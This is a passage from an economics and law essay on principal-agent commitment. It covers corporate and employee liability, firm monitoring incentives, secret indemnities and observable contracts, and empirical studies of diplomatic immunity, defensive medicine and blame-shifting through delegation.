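The firm pays the employee an extra $1,000 for the risk of the fine and $2,000 for the effort of being careful, but it saves $15,000 in damages, so it wants the state to be able to fine its employees. Polinsky and Shavell would reduce the firm's damages by the amount of the fine. The firm already pays for the fine through wages, so if it also paid full damages, it would charge more for its product than the product costs society.

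In this example, a $34,000 fine would be enough to make the employee careful. If the firm's damages were raised instead, the firm could pay him about $66,700 unless there was an accident, but it would find this worthwhile only if its damages were at least $1.2 million. Its costs would then be at least $78,000 per employee, compared with $37,000 under the combined penalties.

The employee needs the fine because he does not share the firm's goals. If he were aligned with the firm, he would take care without any penalty of his own, because $2,000 spent on care saves the firm $15,000 in damages. Polinsky and Shavell's argument therefore supports exposing employees to personal penalties when they have their own interests, even when the firm can pay for all the harm. For an aligned agent, personal penalties help only if the sanction on the principal is too small.

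Fines may still be insufficient if employees are poor. In that case, Polinsky and Shavell favour the threat of prison if its social cost is low enough. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) likewise treat prison as a second-best alternative when limited assets or legal caps keep an employee's fines too low. Polinsky and Shavell would penalise employees only for negligence, but hold the firm liable for every accident. If courts made no mistakes, employees would take the required care and nobody would go to prison.

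But courts make mistakes. Employees who might be penalised despite being careful may take excessive precautions or avoid useful work, as officials may when people can sue them. Polinsky and Shavell accept that legal error generally weakens the case for penalising employees.

### Monitoring and reporting

Penalising the firm can also discourage it from looking for wrongdoing. Arlen and Kraakman point out that a firm's monitoring deters some employees from breaking the law but also makes the authorities more likely to find out about those who break it anyway. A firm that is strictly liable for its employees' wrongs may therefore be better off not knowing about them.

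For example, suppose a firm's employees commit ten wrongs a year, each of which does 20 of harm. The authorities detect one in five, so the law sets the fine at 100 to make the expected fine for each wrong equal to the harm. The firm expects to pay 200 a year. A monitoring programme would reduce the number of wrongs to six but let the authorities detect half of them. The firm would then expect to pay 300, so it would refuse to monitor even if monitoring were free. Doubling the fine would increase what the firm saves by refusing from 100 to 200.

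Measures that prevent wrongdoing without making detection more likely do not have this drawback. A firm that locks up its painkillers or requires two signatures on every payment reduces its liability without giving the authorities any new evidence. Arlen and Kraakman think strict liability usually works well for such measures, because the firm knows better than a court which precautions suit it.

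Strict liability also gives the firm a commitment problem. The firm may warn employees that it will investigate and report any crime, but once somebody has committed one, investigating costs money and reporting could lead to a fine. Employees who foresee this will not take the warning seriously.

Arlen and Kraakman propose high penalties for firms, reduced for those that monitor, investigate and report as the law requires. A firm that does everything required would still pay a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. In the example, the fine for a firm that monitored would fall to 40, because the authorities would detect half the wrongs. The firm would expect to pay 120 a year for the six remaining wrongs, compared with 200 if it did not monitor. Its saving of 80 equals the reduction in harm, so it would monitor whenever doing so was worth the cost to society.

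American law had already moved in this direction. Federal sentencing guidelines from 1991 reduce the penalty for firms that carry out certain compliance duties, and by the end of 1996 at least 18 states gave companies' environmental audits some form of legal privilege. Arlen and Kraakman judged that neither reform gave firms adequate incentives to monitor, investigate and report. The legal scholars Hamdani and Klement argue that penalties severe enough to threaten a firm's survival may discourage monitoring in professional firms, such as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction.

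Concealment is also a problem when the agent is aligned, because an aligned agent will help the principal hide a breach whose exposure would cost the principal money. If hiding the evidence reduces p from 0.5 to 0.1 in the one-shot game, a fine of 13.3 on the principal provides deterrence of only 0.67, far below the gain of 6. The principal could make its promise more credible by agreeing to keep records that outsiders can inspect and to pay a larger penalty if any are missing. The outsider would then have to check only that the records were complete, which may be easier than proving a breach.

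## Whether exposure or insulation can be secretly undone

An outsider who relies on an exposed agent has to know what the agent would really lose by breaking the promise. A supplier can read the law that makes a company's negotiator personally liable, but she cannot see whether the company has privately offered him a bonus for breaking the contract or promised to pay any damages he owes.

Suppose the negotiator in the one-shot game cares only about his own money and earns a flat wage. He gains nothing from a breach, so even a small sanction would deter him if the company could not secretly pay him to breach. With p = 0.5, q = 0.05 and a sanction of 4, breaking the deal adds 1.8 to his expected loss. But the company gains 6 from a breach, so it can secretly offer him 3. He then expects to gain 1.2, the company keeps the other 3, and the supplier bears the loss.

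The company cannot profit from such an offer if the sanction is at least 13.3, because the bonus would then have to be at least 6. A sanction of 13.3 is also the smallest that deters an aligned agent. A supplier who cannot rule out secret bonuses should therefore assume that the negotiator will act as if he shared the company's goals, and ask for a sanction that outweighs the company's gain. The one thing in her favor is that the negotiator has to trust the company to pay him. He can hardly sue for a secret bonus, and the company has no further need to pay him once he has broken the deal.

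### Buying a release

A penalty owed to a private party is easier to undo than one imposed by a court. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. The seller now seems forced to accept $16,000. But she can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise. The third party would win nothing from that sale, so he has good reason to take her money.

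A promise can be undone in the same way. Suppose an agent will forfeit 15 to a bank if he breaks a deal with a supplier. Once the supplier has delivered, the principal can offer the bank 1 to cancel the forfeit. The bank would get nothing if the agent kept his word, so it accepts, and the principal still gains 5 from the breach. If the forfeit were payable to the supplier, the principal would need her consent to cancel it, and she would want at least as much as the breach would cost her.

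Schelling suggests making the third party hard to reach, or betting with so many people that buying them all out would cost too much. He also imagines institutions whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. Cai and Cont (2001) note in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* that a seller who uses delegates for many similar sales has such a reputation to protect.

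A principal can sometimes undo an agent's insulation as well. A diplomat's immunity belongs to the state that sent him, and that state can waive it. A host government that cannot prosecute an ambassador may press his government for a waiver, and an ambassador who expects his government to give in has reason to fear prosecution.

### Contracts that outsiders can see

Visible contracts that nobody can rewrite are powerful commitments. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied games in which principals hire delegates to play for them and everyone knows the delegates' contracts. They showed that suitable contracts can make any Pareto optimal outcome the only one that rational delegates would reach, and used a duopoly as their example. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can be made better off without making another worse off.

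In the earlier duopoly, the firms made 20 units each and earned 400, but they would earn 450 each by making 15. Each owner could publicly promise her manager a fixed bonus if the firm earns at least 450 and nothing otherwise. If the other firm makes 15 units, a manager could earn 506 for his firm by making 22.5, but his bonus would be no larger, so he is content with 15. Cai and Cont call this a target contract. They say the general result requires that every principal can hire a delegate, that the contracts are visible and fixed, and that the delegates raise no incentive problems of their own.

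### Contracts that outsiders cannot see

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a secret contract can have the same effect as a public one. An owner in the duopoly could gain by publicly giving her manager a reason to make 30 units, because the rival would cut back to 15. If the rival cannot see the contract, he has no reason to cut back from 20. A manager who made 30 units anyway would push the price down to 40, and the firm would earn only 300. The owner does better to tell the manager to maximise profit.

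Katz's general result concerns Nash equilibria, in which each player's conduct is a best response to the other's. He argued that secret contracts do not change equilibrium outcomes if two conditions hold and everyone knows they hold. Some contract must solve the ordinary problems of motivating the agent, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. He thought these conditions would typically fail. For example, an owner who cannot observe her salesman's effort may have to pay him commission. Competitors who know this is normal will expect him to sell aggressively, even though they have never seen his contract.

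An aligned agent creates no such problems of motivation, so Katz's negative result applies most strongly to the agents considered here. In the one-shot game, the only equilibrium outcome is no deal. A private contract that punishes the agent for breach cannot change this if the outsider cannot inspect it, because once a deal was agreed, the principal would want to have signed a different contract.

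Secrecy can weaken threats less than it weakens promises. In an example from *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002), a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays for herself will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1.

The responder can instead hire an agent on a tough contract, which pays him only if he refuses low offers and accepts high ones. If the proposer knows she has hired someone but cannot see the contract, he will make the high offer if he thinks the chance that it is tough is at least four in five. Koçkesen and Ok argue that he should think so, because hiring an agent costs money and she would gain nothing by paying one to accept the $1 that she could have accepted herself. Other equilibria exist in which she hires nobody, but they depend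 on the proposer treating any unexpected hiring as a mistake.

A successful threat never has to be carried out, so the responder has no reason to regret the tough contract if the proposer makes the high offer. But a promise has to be kept after the outsider has done her part, which is when the principal would prefer a different contract.

### Contracts that the parties can rewrite

The responder's threat still depends on nobody changing the contract. If the proposer makes a low offer, the responder and her agent together give up $1 by refusing it, so both could gain by agreeing on new terms. A proposer who expects them to do so will make the low offer. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) explains that third-party contracts have no strategic effect if the parties can renegotiate without friction, whether or not outsiders can see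 the contracts.

A contract can be hard to renegotiate when one party lacks information the other has. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's bargaining example, the responder would get 1 from accepting a low offer and 3 from accepting a high one. She signs a contract to pay a third party a fee, which falls by 1 if she refuses the offer. The discount makes her willing to refuse a low offer. If she receives one, she could propose a smaller fee for accepting it, which would leave both her and the third party better off. But the third party cannot see the offer. He rejects the new fee because he suspects that she has received a high offer and merely wants to pay less. In another of their examples, the possibility of renegotiation removes the commitment even though the third party knows just as little.

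*Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, a study of managers' contracts in a duopoly, finds that contracts keep their strategic value if owners can renegotiate them only before they become common knowledge.

### Outsiders who see imperfectly

Most outsiders know something about an agent's position but may be mistaken. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight errors of observation can eliminate the advantage of moving first. The game below, which Huck and Müller (1998) used to test his claim in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, shows why. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's, in German marks.

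| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader holds back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's move, she will yield if the leader expands and resist otherwise, so the leader expands and gets 4.80. Now suppose she instead receives a report of the move that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If she were certain that the leader would expand, she would dismiss any report to the contrary as an error and yield anyway. But then the leader could hold back and get 6.40. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, the leader holds back and the follower resists, just as they would if she had no report.

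A principal who appoints an exposed agent has the same temptation. If suppliers were so sure the agent was exposed that they dismissed every rumour of a secret indemnity, the principal would gain by granting one.

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. In one such equilibrium, with 1 per cent noise, the leader expands 99 per cent of the time. The follower always yields after a report of expansion, and yields about half the time after a report that the leader held back. The leader's average payoff is about 4.78, almost as high as with perfect observation.

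Huck and Müller's experiment, with 142 subjects in Berlin, supports the reply. With 1 per cent noise, 19 of 20 leaders expanded in the fifth and last round. With 10 per cent noise, 7 of 20 expanded in the first round and 14 in the fifth. In a separate session with the same noise, the number rose from 3 to 9 of 11 over ten rounds. Followers mostly treated the report as true, and leaders learned to rely on this.

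The early rounds may be a better guide to a single large contract, since its parties get no practice. The laboratory errors were also random, whereas a principal who hides an indemnity is trying to deceive.

Even reliable checking can fail to support a commitment if it is costly. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader's action makes payoffs the same as if the follower could not observe it. A follower who is sure what she would find will not pay to look, and a leader who knows the follower isn't looking has no reason to keep the commitment. This result also depends on the model. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower choose how accurate a report to buy, and finds an equilibrium with randomisation that fully preserves the value of commitment.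 *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) gives a condition under which the leader also keeps an advantage in a noisy duopoly. An outsider who cannot afford to check every agent might therefore do well to check some of them unpredictably.

Honest principals suffer if outsiders cannot check whether an agent's exposure has been secretly undone. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) defines a contract's credibility as the probability the other party assigns to the principal honouring it. Suppose a supplier gains 4 from an honoured deal and loses 6 from a broken one, so she will deal only if credibility is at least 60 per cent. If she believes that half of all principals have secretly undone their agents' exposure, she will refuse to deal with any of them, including those whose agents really are exposed.

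### When a public contract costs more

Publicity does not always help the principal. *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (Li 2025), a preliminary paper, studies a principal who can contract with an agent but not with an outsider whose actions affect them both. The agent and the outsider act at the same time, so each has to guess what the other will do.

In the duopoly, suppose a government publicly offers its domestic firm a subsidy for making 30 units, hoping that a foreign rival will cut its output from 20 to 15. If the firm expects the rival to make 15, a subsidy of just over 56 is enough, because without it the firm would earn 506 from its best output and 450 from making 30. But if it expects the rival to stay at 20, it will make 30 only for a subsidy of at least 100. With a subsidy of 60, the rival could either cut back or stay at 20. A government that wants to be certain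 the rival will cut back has to pay more. Li's method of also subsidising intermediate outputs, which the firm will not choose, would reduce the bill from 100 to about 75.

A private contract cannot influence the rival in advance, but the government no longer has to pay to remove this doubt. Li finds that a principal who will accept a public contract only if it has a single equilibrium can be strictly better off with a private one. The result requires that the principal cannot contract with the outsider, and that the agent's and outsider's actions either encourage each other or discourage each other. The private contract is typically better when it too would have only one equilibrium. If the principal is willing to assume that everyone will settle on the equilibrium it prefers, the public contract is typically better.

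This gives a principal little reason to hide an agent's exposure when making a promise. In the one-shot game, the agent acts after the supplier, who can predict the agent's action from a public sanction, so the doubt that makes public contracts expensive in Li's model does not arise.

### Indemnity and insurance

A principal can compensate an agent for the risk of wrongful sanctions in advance or afterwards. In the one-shot game, an extra 0.67 in wages covers the risk of a 13.3 sanction. The agent receives the money whether or not he keeps the promise and still pays any sanction himself, so his incentive to keep the promise is unchanged.

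If the agent cares only about himself, reimbursing him afterwards removes that reason to keep the deal, and even a tiny bonus would persuade him to break it. If the agent is aligned, reimbursement moves the loss to the principal, and by the earlier equivalence result the agent still keeps the deal if the principal can pay. Reimbursement can still weaken deterrence if the agent is more risk-averse than the principal. In the earlier example, a sanction of 8.9 was enough to deter the risk-averse agent, but if a risk-neutral principal pays, the sanction has to be 13.3.

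The principal often knows better than a court whether agents kept their promises, so it could indemnify only those who did and leave the rest exposed. But outsiders have little reason to believe that a principal that has profited from a breach would refuse to indemnify the agent responsible.

Insurance is a greater threat to an aligned agent's promise because it takes the loss away from both the principal and the agent. Suppose the sanction is 20 and an insurer pays 80 per cent of it for a fixed premium. The remaining 4 provides deterrence of only 1.8, while breach gains them 6. The promise is credible only if the principal and agent together still bear at least 13.3, directly or through higher premiums after a claim.

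Employers can undo personal liability almost completely, as they do for American police officers. People can sue officers individually for violating their civil rights. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), the law professor Joanna Schwartz used public records to find out who paid the plaintiffs between 2006 and 2011 in 44 of the country's largest police agencies and 37 small and medium-sized ones. In the large agencies, officers contributed to about 0.4 per cent of the some 9,225 cases in which plaintiffs received money, and paid 0.02 per cent of the total of more than $730 million. Officers in the smaller agencies paid nothing.

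Governments paid even for officers they had disciplined, dismissed or prosecuted, and even where law or policy prohibited it. No officer in the study paid the punitive damages that a jury awarded against them. Schwartz also describes government lawyers who sought smaller settlements or awards by raising the possibility that officers would have to pay, although the government almost always paid in the end. Outsiders therefore could not reliably learn who would pay from either the written rules or the employer's lawyers. Her figures measure only who paid damages, not other burdens on officers, such as the time and worry of a lawsuit.

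Company directors are nearly as well protected. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found 13 cases since 1980 in which outside directors (those who were not also executives) of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs from their own pockets. In other cases, companies and their insurers covered these payments. Insurance policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a court has made a final finding of it, and most lawsuits settle first.

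Insurers could restore some of the lost deterrence by supervising the companies they cover. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the industry for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers did little of this. Baker and Griffith also criticised American rules for not requiring companies to disclose the details of their directors' insurance, so investors cannot tell how exposed the directors are.

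Outsiders can sometimes insist that agents pay personally. After the telecommunications company WorldCom collapsed in an accounting fraud, the pension fund leading the investors' lawsuit refused to settle with the outside directors unless they paid part of the money themselves. In 2005, the directors agreed to pay nearly $25 million that neither the company nor its insurers would reimburse.

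## What penalties and immunities do to agents' conduct

When someone sues an American police officer or company director, an employer or insurer nearly always pays. The law can therefore expose agents to punishment without much changing what they do. To measure the effect of exposure, researchers need agents who do similar work but differ in whether outsiders can punish them. Immunities sometimes allow this comparison, because they may end on a known date or protect an agent from only some of the people the agent deals with.

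### Evidence of deterrence

New York police could ticket illegally parked cars belonging to diplomats at the United Nations, but diplomatic immunity prevented the city from collecting the fines. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million. In October 2002, the US State Department let the city take away the diplomatic plates of any car with three or more unpaid tickets.

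*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) compares the missions of 149 countries in the five years before this change and the three years after it. The average mission's unpaid tickets fell by 98 per cent, from about 196 a year to fewer than four. Kuwait's nine diplomats had the worst record, and their average fell from 249 unpaid tickets each per year to 0.15.

Even when Fisman and Miguel counted paid tickets as well as unpaid ones, their estimate implied that diplomats' parking tickets fell by about 97 per cent. Most of the change therefore came from diplomats parking illegally less often, not from paying more of their tickets.

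The study has no comparison group, so other causes could have contributed to the fall in tickets. Tickets had already fallen after the attacks of September 2001, though the second fall was much sharper and came just as the city began removing plates. A bigger difficulty is that American law began at the same time to let the city ask the State Department to deduct 110 per cent of a country's parking debts from its foreign aid. The American government never did this, but the threat may have led some missions to discipline their staff. The study therefore cannot fully separate the effect of penalising agents from that of threatening their principals.

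When they parked illegally, these diplomats were mostly serving themselves rather than acting as aligned agents. A foreign ministry gains little when its attaché parks illegally, and the missions' own vehicles accounted for only a fifth of the tickets. Fisman and Miguel found similar patterns when they looked only at tickets issued between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., more than five blocks from the UN complex. The study therefore shows that a small, reliable penalty can stop agents from serving themselves. An aligned agent who breaks a promise does so for the principal's benefit, and may respond differently to such a penalty.

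Illegal parking is also easy to judge. Anyone can see whether a car is in front of a fire hydrant, so the city can punish real violations far more often than imaginary ones. Diplomatic immunity exists because a hostile government might invent charges against a foreign envoy, and we can learn little from New York's experience with parking about how envoys would behave under that threat.

Even without penalties, many diplomats obeyed the rules. Those from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan left almost no tickets unpaid before 2002. Fisman and Miguel found that moving from Nigeria's level on a corruption index to Norway's was associated with about 80 per cent fewer unpaid tickets, and the result held after they accounted for national income. Outsiders dealing with an agent they cannot punish may therefore learn something from how the principal's other officials behave. But unpaid tickets rose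 the longer a diplomat stayed in New York, and they rose fastest, in proportional terms, among diplomats from the least corrupt countries.

Immunity from prosecution covers much more serious conduct than parking violations. More than 70 per cent of democracies give elected politicians some protection from arrest or prosecution. In El Salvador, prosecutors could do nothing when a drunken congressman shot and wounded a police officer. Reddy, Schularick and Skreta (2013), in *Immunity*, measured how strong this protection was in 73 democracies and compared it with levels of corruption. Their score combines 18 variables that describe how hard immunity is to lift, how long it lasts, and which acts and legal steps it covers.

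A cross-country study found more corruption in countries with stronger immunity, after controlling for income, electoral rules and openness to trade. The relationship was much stronger where judges were independent, while the effect of immunity was ambiguous where courts were weak. The results were similar whether corruption was measured by perceptions or by reported incidents.

This roughly matches the bribe-and-threat model's prediction that immunity increases corruption when courts are good and reduces it when they are bad. The French revolutionaries who declared members of the National Assembly inviolable in 1789 had reason to distrust the courts, since the old regime still controlled the judiciary. But the evidence for the prediction about bad courts is weak. The ambiguous result in countries with weak courts could mean that immunity protects honest politicians there, that it has no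 effect, or that corruption is harder to measure.

Corrupt politicians might also write themselves stronger immunities, in which case corruption would cause immunity instead of the reverse. Reddy and colleagues reply that the rules rarely change after a country's first democratic constitution. Argentina, for example, has strong immunity and a lot of corruption, but its rules have stayed essentially the same for 160 years. Today's politicians are therefore unlikely to have written the rules for their own benefit. But some older feature of a country, such as a powerful landowning class, could still have led its founders to adopt strong immunity and encouraged corruption ever since.

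The comparison also mixes two effects. Immunity may tempt a given politician to take bribes, and it may attract more dishonest people into politics. Reddy and colleagues include both in their theoretical model, but we can't tell from a country's overall level of corruption which matters more. The distinction matters to a principal who has already found an aligned agent, because only the second effect could hurt that principal, when it next has to recruit.

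Both studies are therefore evidence that penalties deter misconduct, and the parking study's evidence is much stronger. But they mainly concern agents who put their own interests first.

### Evidence of over-caution

Judge Learned Hand feared that officials whom anyone could sue would be too timid to do their jobs. Researchers can look for a similar effect among doctors. If a doctor orders a test only because skipping it might lead to a lawsuit, the health system pays for care that does the patient little good. Critics call this defensive medicine.

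Suppose a scan costs 200 and its expected benefit to the patient is worth 150. A doctor who cared only about health and cost would skip it. But if skipping it raises the doctor's expected loss from lawsuits by 60, the doctor will order it, and the health system will be 50 worse off.

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber 2019) studies the US Military Health System, where patients' right to sue depends on who they are and where they are treated. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their dependents can, as can any patient the system sends to a civilian hospital. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the research, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). The analysis focused on inpatients, partly because their treatment carries a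 greater risk of lawsuits.

Military and civilian hospitals differ in many ways besides liability, so the researchers used patients who could sue in either place to estimate those other differences. To take invented figures, suppose care in military hospitals costs 10 per cent less than in civilian ones for active-duty patients, and 5 per cent less for other patients. The 5 per cent that both groups share would come from the other differences between the hospitals, and the remaining 5 per cent would arise because active-duty patients cannot sue military hospitals. The researchers also used the closure of several base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients from places where they could not sue to places where they could.

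Both methods gave about the same answer. Patients who could not sue received about 5 per cent less care, and NBER reports that they had 22 per cent less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients in outcomes that included deaths and hospital readmissions, though they call their evidence suggestive.

Of the three field studies, this is the only one in which immunity looks better for the principal. The right to sue raised the health system's costs, and the researchers could not detect any improvement in patients' health from it. The doctors had fairly good reasons to act as the system wanted, since they were more likely than other doctors to receive a salary, and so fewer of them earned more by ordering more tests. The way the doctors were paid and the unusually good health of the patients make it hard to know whether the same figures would apply elsewhere.

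The study measures the effect of a patient's right to sue, which involves more than a doctor's personal financial risk. The Gonzalez Act, a 1976 federal law, directs claims about military doctors' care to the government instead of the doctors. Some of the doctors who practised more cautiously were therefore not risking their savings. They may have been trying to protect the government's money, or to avoid the trouble and reputational damage a claim can bring. If so, moving liability from agents to the principal would not stop agents from being too cautious.

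Fear of lawsuits doesn't always lead to more treatment. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020), a companion study of childbirth, found suggestive evidence that immunity increased the use of caesareans and the intensity of treatment, again without measurable harm. A caesarean can itself go wrong, so doctors who expect lawsuits might sometimes avoid it. A principal who worries about over-caution needs to know which choice is more likely to bring a complaint, because agents who can be punished will tend to avoid it.

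Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023), in *Public and Private Options in Practice*, found that childbirth care off military bases used slightly more resources and produced notably better outcomes than care on base. Comparing active-duty patients with dependents removes such a difference in quality between hospitals only if it affects both groups equally.

A 5 per cent change in care is far from the paralysis Hand predicted. But officials who can avoid risk by doing nothing may be much more cautious than these doctors were. A doctor cannot escape liability by sending every patient home, whereas a prosecutor who drops a difficult case may face no consequences.

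### Whom outsiders punish

The field studies look at how agents respond when outsiders can punish them. A principal also needs to know whom outsiders will choose to punish. If outsiders blame the agent for a decision that benefited both the agent and the principal, the principal may be able to profit from conduct it would not have dared to engage in itself.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with students in Zurich. Each group consisted of a principal, a possible agent and two outsiders, with 20 points to divide, each worth about $2.40. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair split gave the principal and the agent 9 each and the outsiders 1 each. The principal could choose a split or hand the choice to the agent, who could not refuse.

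One randomly chosen outsider could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others, in any combination. Outsiders had to say in advance what they would do in each possible situation, so the researchers also learned how they would have responded to choices that nobody in their group made. Other versions of the game left out punishment, delegation or both.

This agent is close to the aligned agent in the earlier models. The agent earns the same as the principal from either split and also bears any personal punishment. But the agent has no financial reason to care about punishment that falls on the principal, so their interests match only before outsiders respond.

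In one variation, the principal could delegate to a computerised die but not to the agent. Everyone knew that the die chose the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. In another, the principal could choose the fair split or delegate, so only the agent could choose the unfair split. The table shows how many points outsiders took on average after an unfair split.

| Version of the game | Who chose the unfair split | Taken from the principal | Taken from the agent | Total from both |
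|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Principal | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
| Main | Agent | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| Delegation to a die | Principal | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| Delegation to a die | Die | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |
| Principal can only be fair or delegate | Agent | 1.53 | 2.85 | 4.38 |

In the main version, delegation hardly changed how much the outsiders took in total, but the principal's share of the loss fell from 85 per cent when the principal made the unfair choice to 25 per cent when the agent made it.

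The die is the closest thing in this experiment to an insulated agent, since nobody can take points from it. Outsiders punished a principal much more for an unfair roll than for an agent's unfair choice, but about a third less than for choosing the unfair split directly. They did not make up the difference by punishing the agent, who had no say, so total punishment was lower than when the principal chose directly.

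When outsiders could punish, 56 per cent of principals delegated, compared with 17 per cent when outsiders could not. With punishment possible, principals could expect 5.93 points from delegating, compared with 4.80 from choosing the fair split themselves and 4.73 from choosing the unfair one.

Even with experience, outsiders kept punishing principals less when an agent made the unfair choice. Bartling and Fischbacher had 96 students play ten rounds in changing groups. Outsiders took 0.86 points from a principal whose agent was unfair and 3.43 from one who was unfair directly. The share of principals who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

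Outsiders were not necessarily worse off for being lenient towards principals. In the versions with punishment, 39 per cent of groups ended with an unfair split when delegation was possible and 38 per cent when it was not. Most agents in these versions chose the fair split, perhaps because they expected to be blamed for an unfair one. Eight of the 20 agents who got to decide were unfair, compared with five of six when outsiders could not punish. These numbers are small, but they suggest that punishing agents deterred some unfair choices, even though principals were punished only lightly.

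Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), whose experiment Bartling and Fischbacher discuss, found that delegation in similar games led to more unfair outcomes. They studied how the money was divided, not whom outsiders punished. They attributed the result to each person feeling less responsible when two are involved, since the principal has not made the final choice and the agent is only carrying out the principal's wishes. So a principal may use an agent to avoid feeling guilty, and outsiders who cannot see or punish the agent's choice cannot correct this.

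### Agents who have no choice

Outsiders may have good reason to blame the agent, because the principal in the Zurich game gave up control and the agent could have chosen the fair split. Bartling and Fischbacher use this idea to measure responsibility, dividing blame according to how much each person's action raised the probability of the unfair outcome.

For example, suppose outsiders expect an unfair split in 30 per cent of games before anyone has moved, and in 40 per cent of games where the agent decides. By delegating, the principal raises the probability of an unfair split by 10 percentage points. If the agent then chooses the unfair split, the probability rises by another 60 points, to 100 per cent. The principal is responsible for one-seventh of the outcome and the agent for the rest. The measure assigns no responsibility to chance, so a principal who raises the probability by letting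 a die decide is responsible for the whole outcome.

The measure explained 42 per cent of the variation in punishment, compared with 21 per cent for a measure based only on whether the outcome was unfair and 29 per cent for one based on how unkind each person's action was. But people do not apply the first measure strictly, since they seem to have given the die some of the principal's blame.

If outsiders did reason this way, an agent known to be aligned with a greedy principal would give that principal little protection. Suppose everyone believes the agent will choose the unfair split 95 per cent of the time. Delegation now raises the probability of that split from 30 to 95 per cent, and the agent's choice adds only the last five points. The principal would be responsible for 93 per cent of the outcome, almost as much as if it had chosen the split itself.

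Experiments with powerless agents suggest that real outsiders are more lenient than this. *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman 2011) found that third parties punished a player less for keeping money from a poorer player when the transaction went through an intermediary. As Bartling and Fischbacher describe the game, the principal could share $10 with a recipient directly, or take some or all of it from an intermediary, who would then share only what was left. A fourth player could see everything and punish the principal. Even a principal who took the full $10 from the intermediary, leaving nothing to share, was punished less than one who kept the $10 directly.

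The fourth player in this game could punish only the principal, so using an intermediary reduced total punishment rather than shifting some of it to the intermediary. Inexperience with the principal's role also seems an unlikely explanation, since Coffman had the subjects play all four roles over four periods. His own explanation is that people judge an act by its direct consequences, and an intermediary puts distance between the principal and the harm.

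*Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary*, the working paper behind Oexl and Grossman's 2013 article, tested whether even a powerless agent can take the blame. Delegating ruled out a fair outcome, yet outsiders punished selfish principals less if they had used an intermediary, and punished the intermediary more. Selfish principals who delegated earned more than those who made a selfish choice openly. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, a later experiment that measured blame-shifting more directly, also found that principals can evade blame by delegating to powerless intermediaries.

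These results are hard to reconcile with the responsibility measure. An intermediary who can only produce a selfish outcome does not make that outcome more likely, so by that measure the principal should get all the blame. Outsiders may react to whoever acts last, without working out who had a real choice. An aligned agent might then make a good scapegoat even when everyone knows what it will do.

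### An exposed agent as a shield

A principal may therefore have a selfish reason to prefer an exposed agent, because outsiders who are angry about a decision can punish the agent instead of the principal. In the earlier models, exposure was valuable because it made the agent keep promises.

The Zurich figures give a rough estimate of how much a principal gains by delegating to an agent instead of a die. Agents chose the unfair split 40 per cent of the time, and the researchers set the die to choose it equally often. A principal could expect 5.93 points after delegating to an agent and 5.07 after delegating to the die. The difference of 0.86 arose entirely because outsiders punished the principal less for delegating to an agent.

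Some businesses openly sell this service. Bartling and Fischbacher quote an advertisement from the McShane Group, which supplied temporary executives to troubled companies. The firm told clients that an interim executive could make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the new permanent leadership would not inherit the resentment. Bartling and Fischbacher also cite the political economist Roland Vaubel, who argued that governments use the International Monetary Fund similarly, letting it impose harsh conditions on borrowers so that no lending country takes the blame.

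The agents in the experiment could not refuse the job or ask for more money. If they could, using them as a shield might not be worthwhile. When the agent rather than the principal made the unfair choice, outsiders took 3.21 more points from the agent and 2.96 fewer from the principal. An agent who foresaw this would want at least 3.21 points to take the blame, which is more than the principal would save, so the principal would do better to make the unfair choice itself. A shield is therefore profitable mainly when agents will accept less, because they underestimate the blame, have no better job or, like an interim executive who will soon leave, don't mind being unpopular.

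An agent can also protect the principal by making outsiders reluctant to punish. In an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), which Bartling and Fischbacher summarise, one person proposed how to divide some money and another could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Proposers earned more when they used an agent whom they could pay to make unfair offers, because the other side became more willing to accept. One possible reason is that a rejection would also have cost the agent his payment, and people willing to hurt a greedy principal may hesitate to hurt the principal's employee as well.

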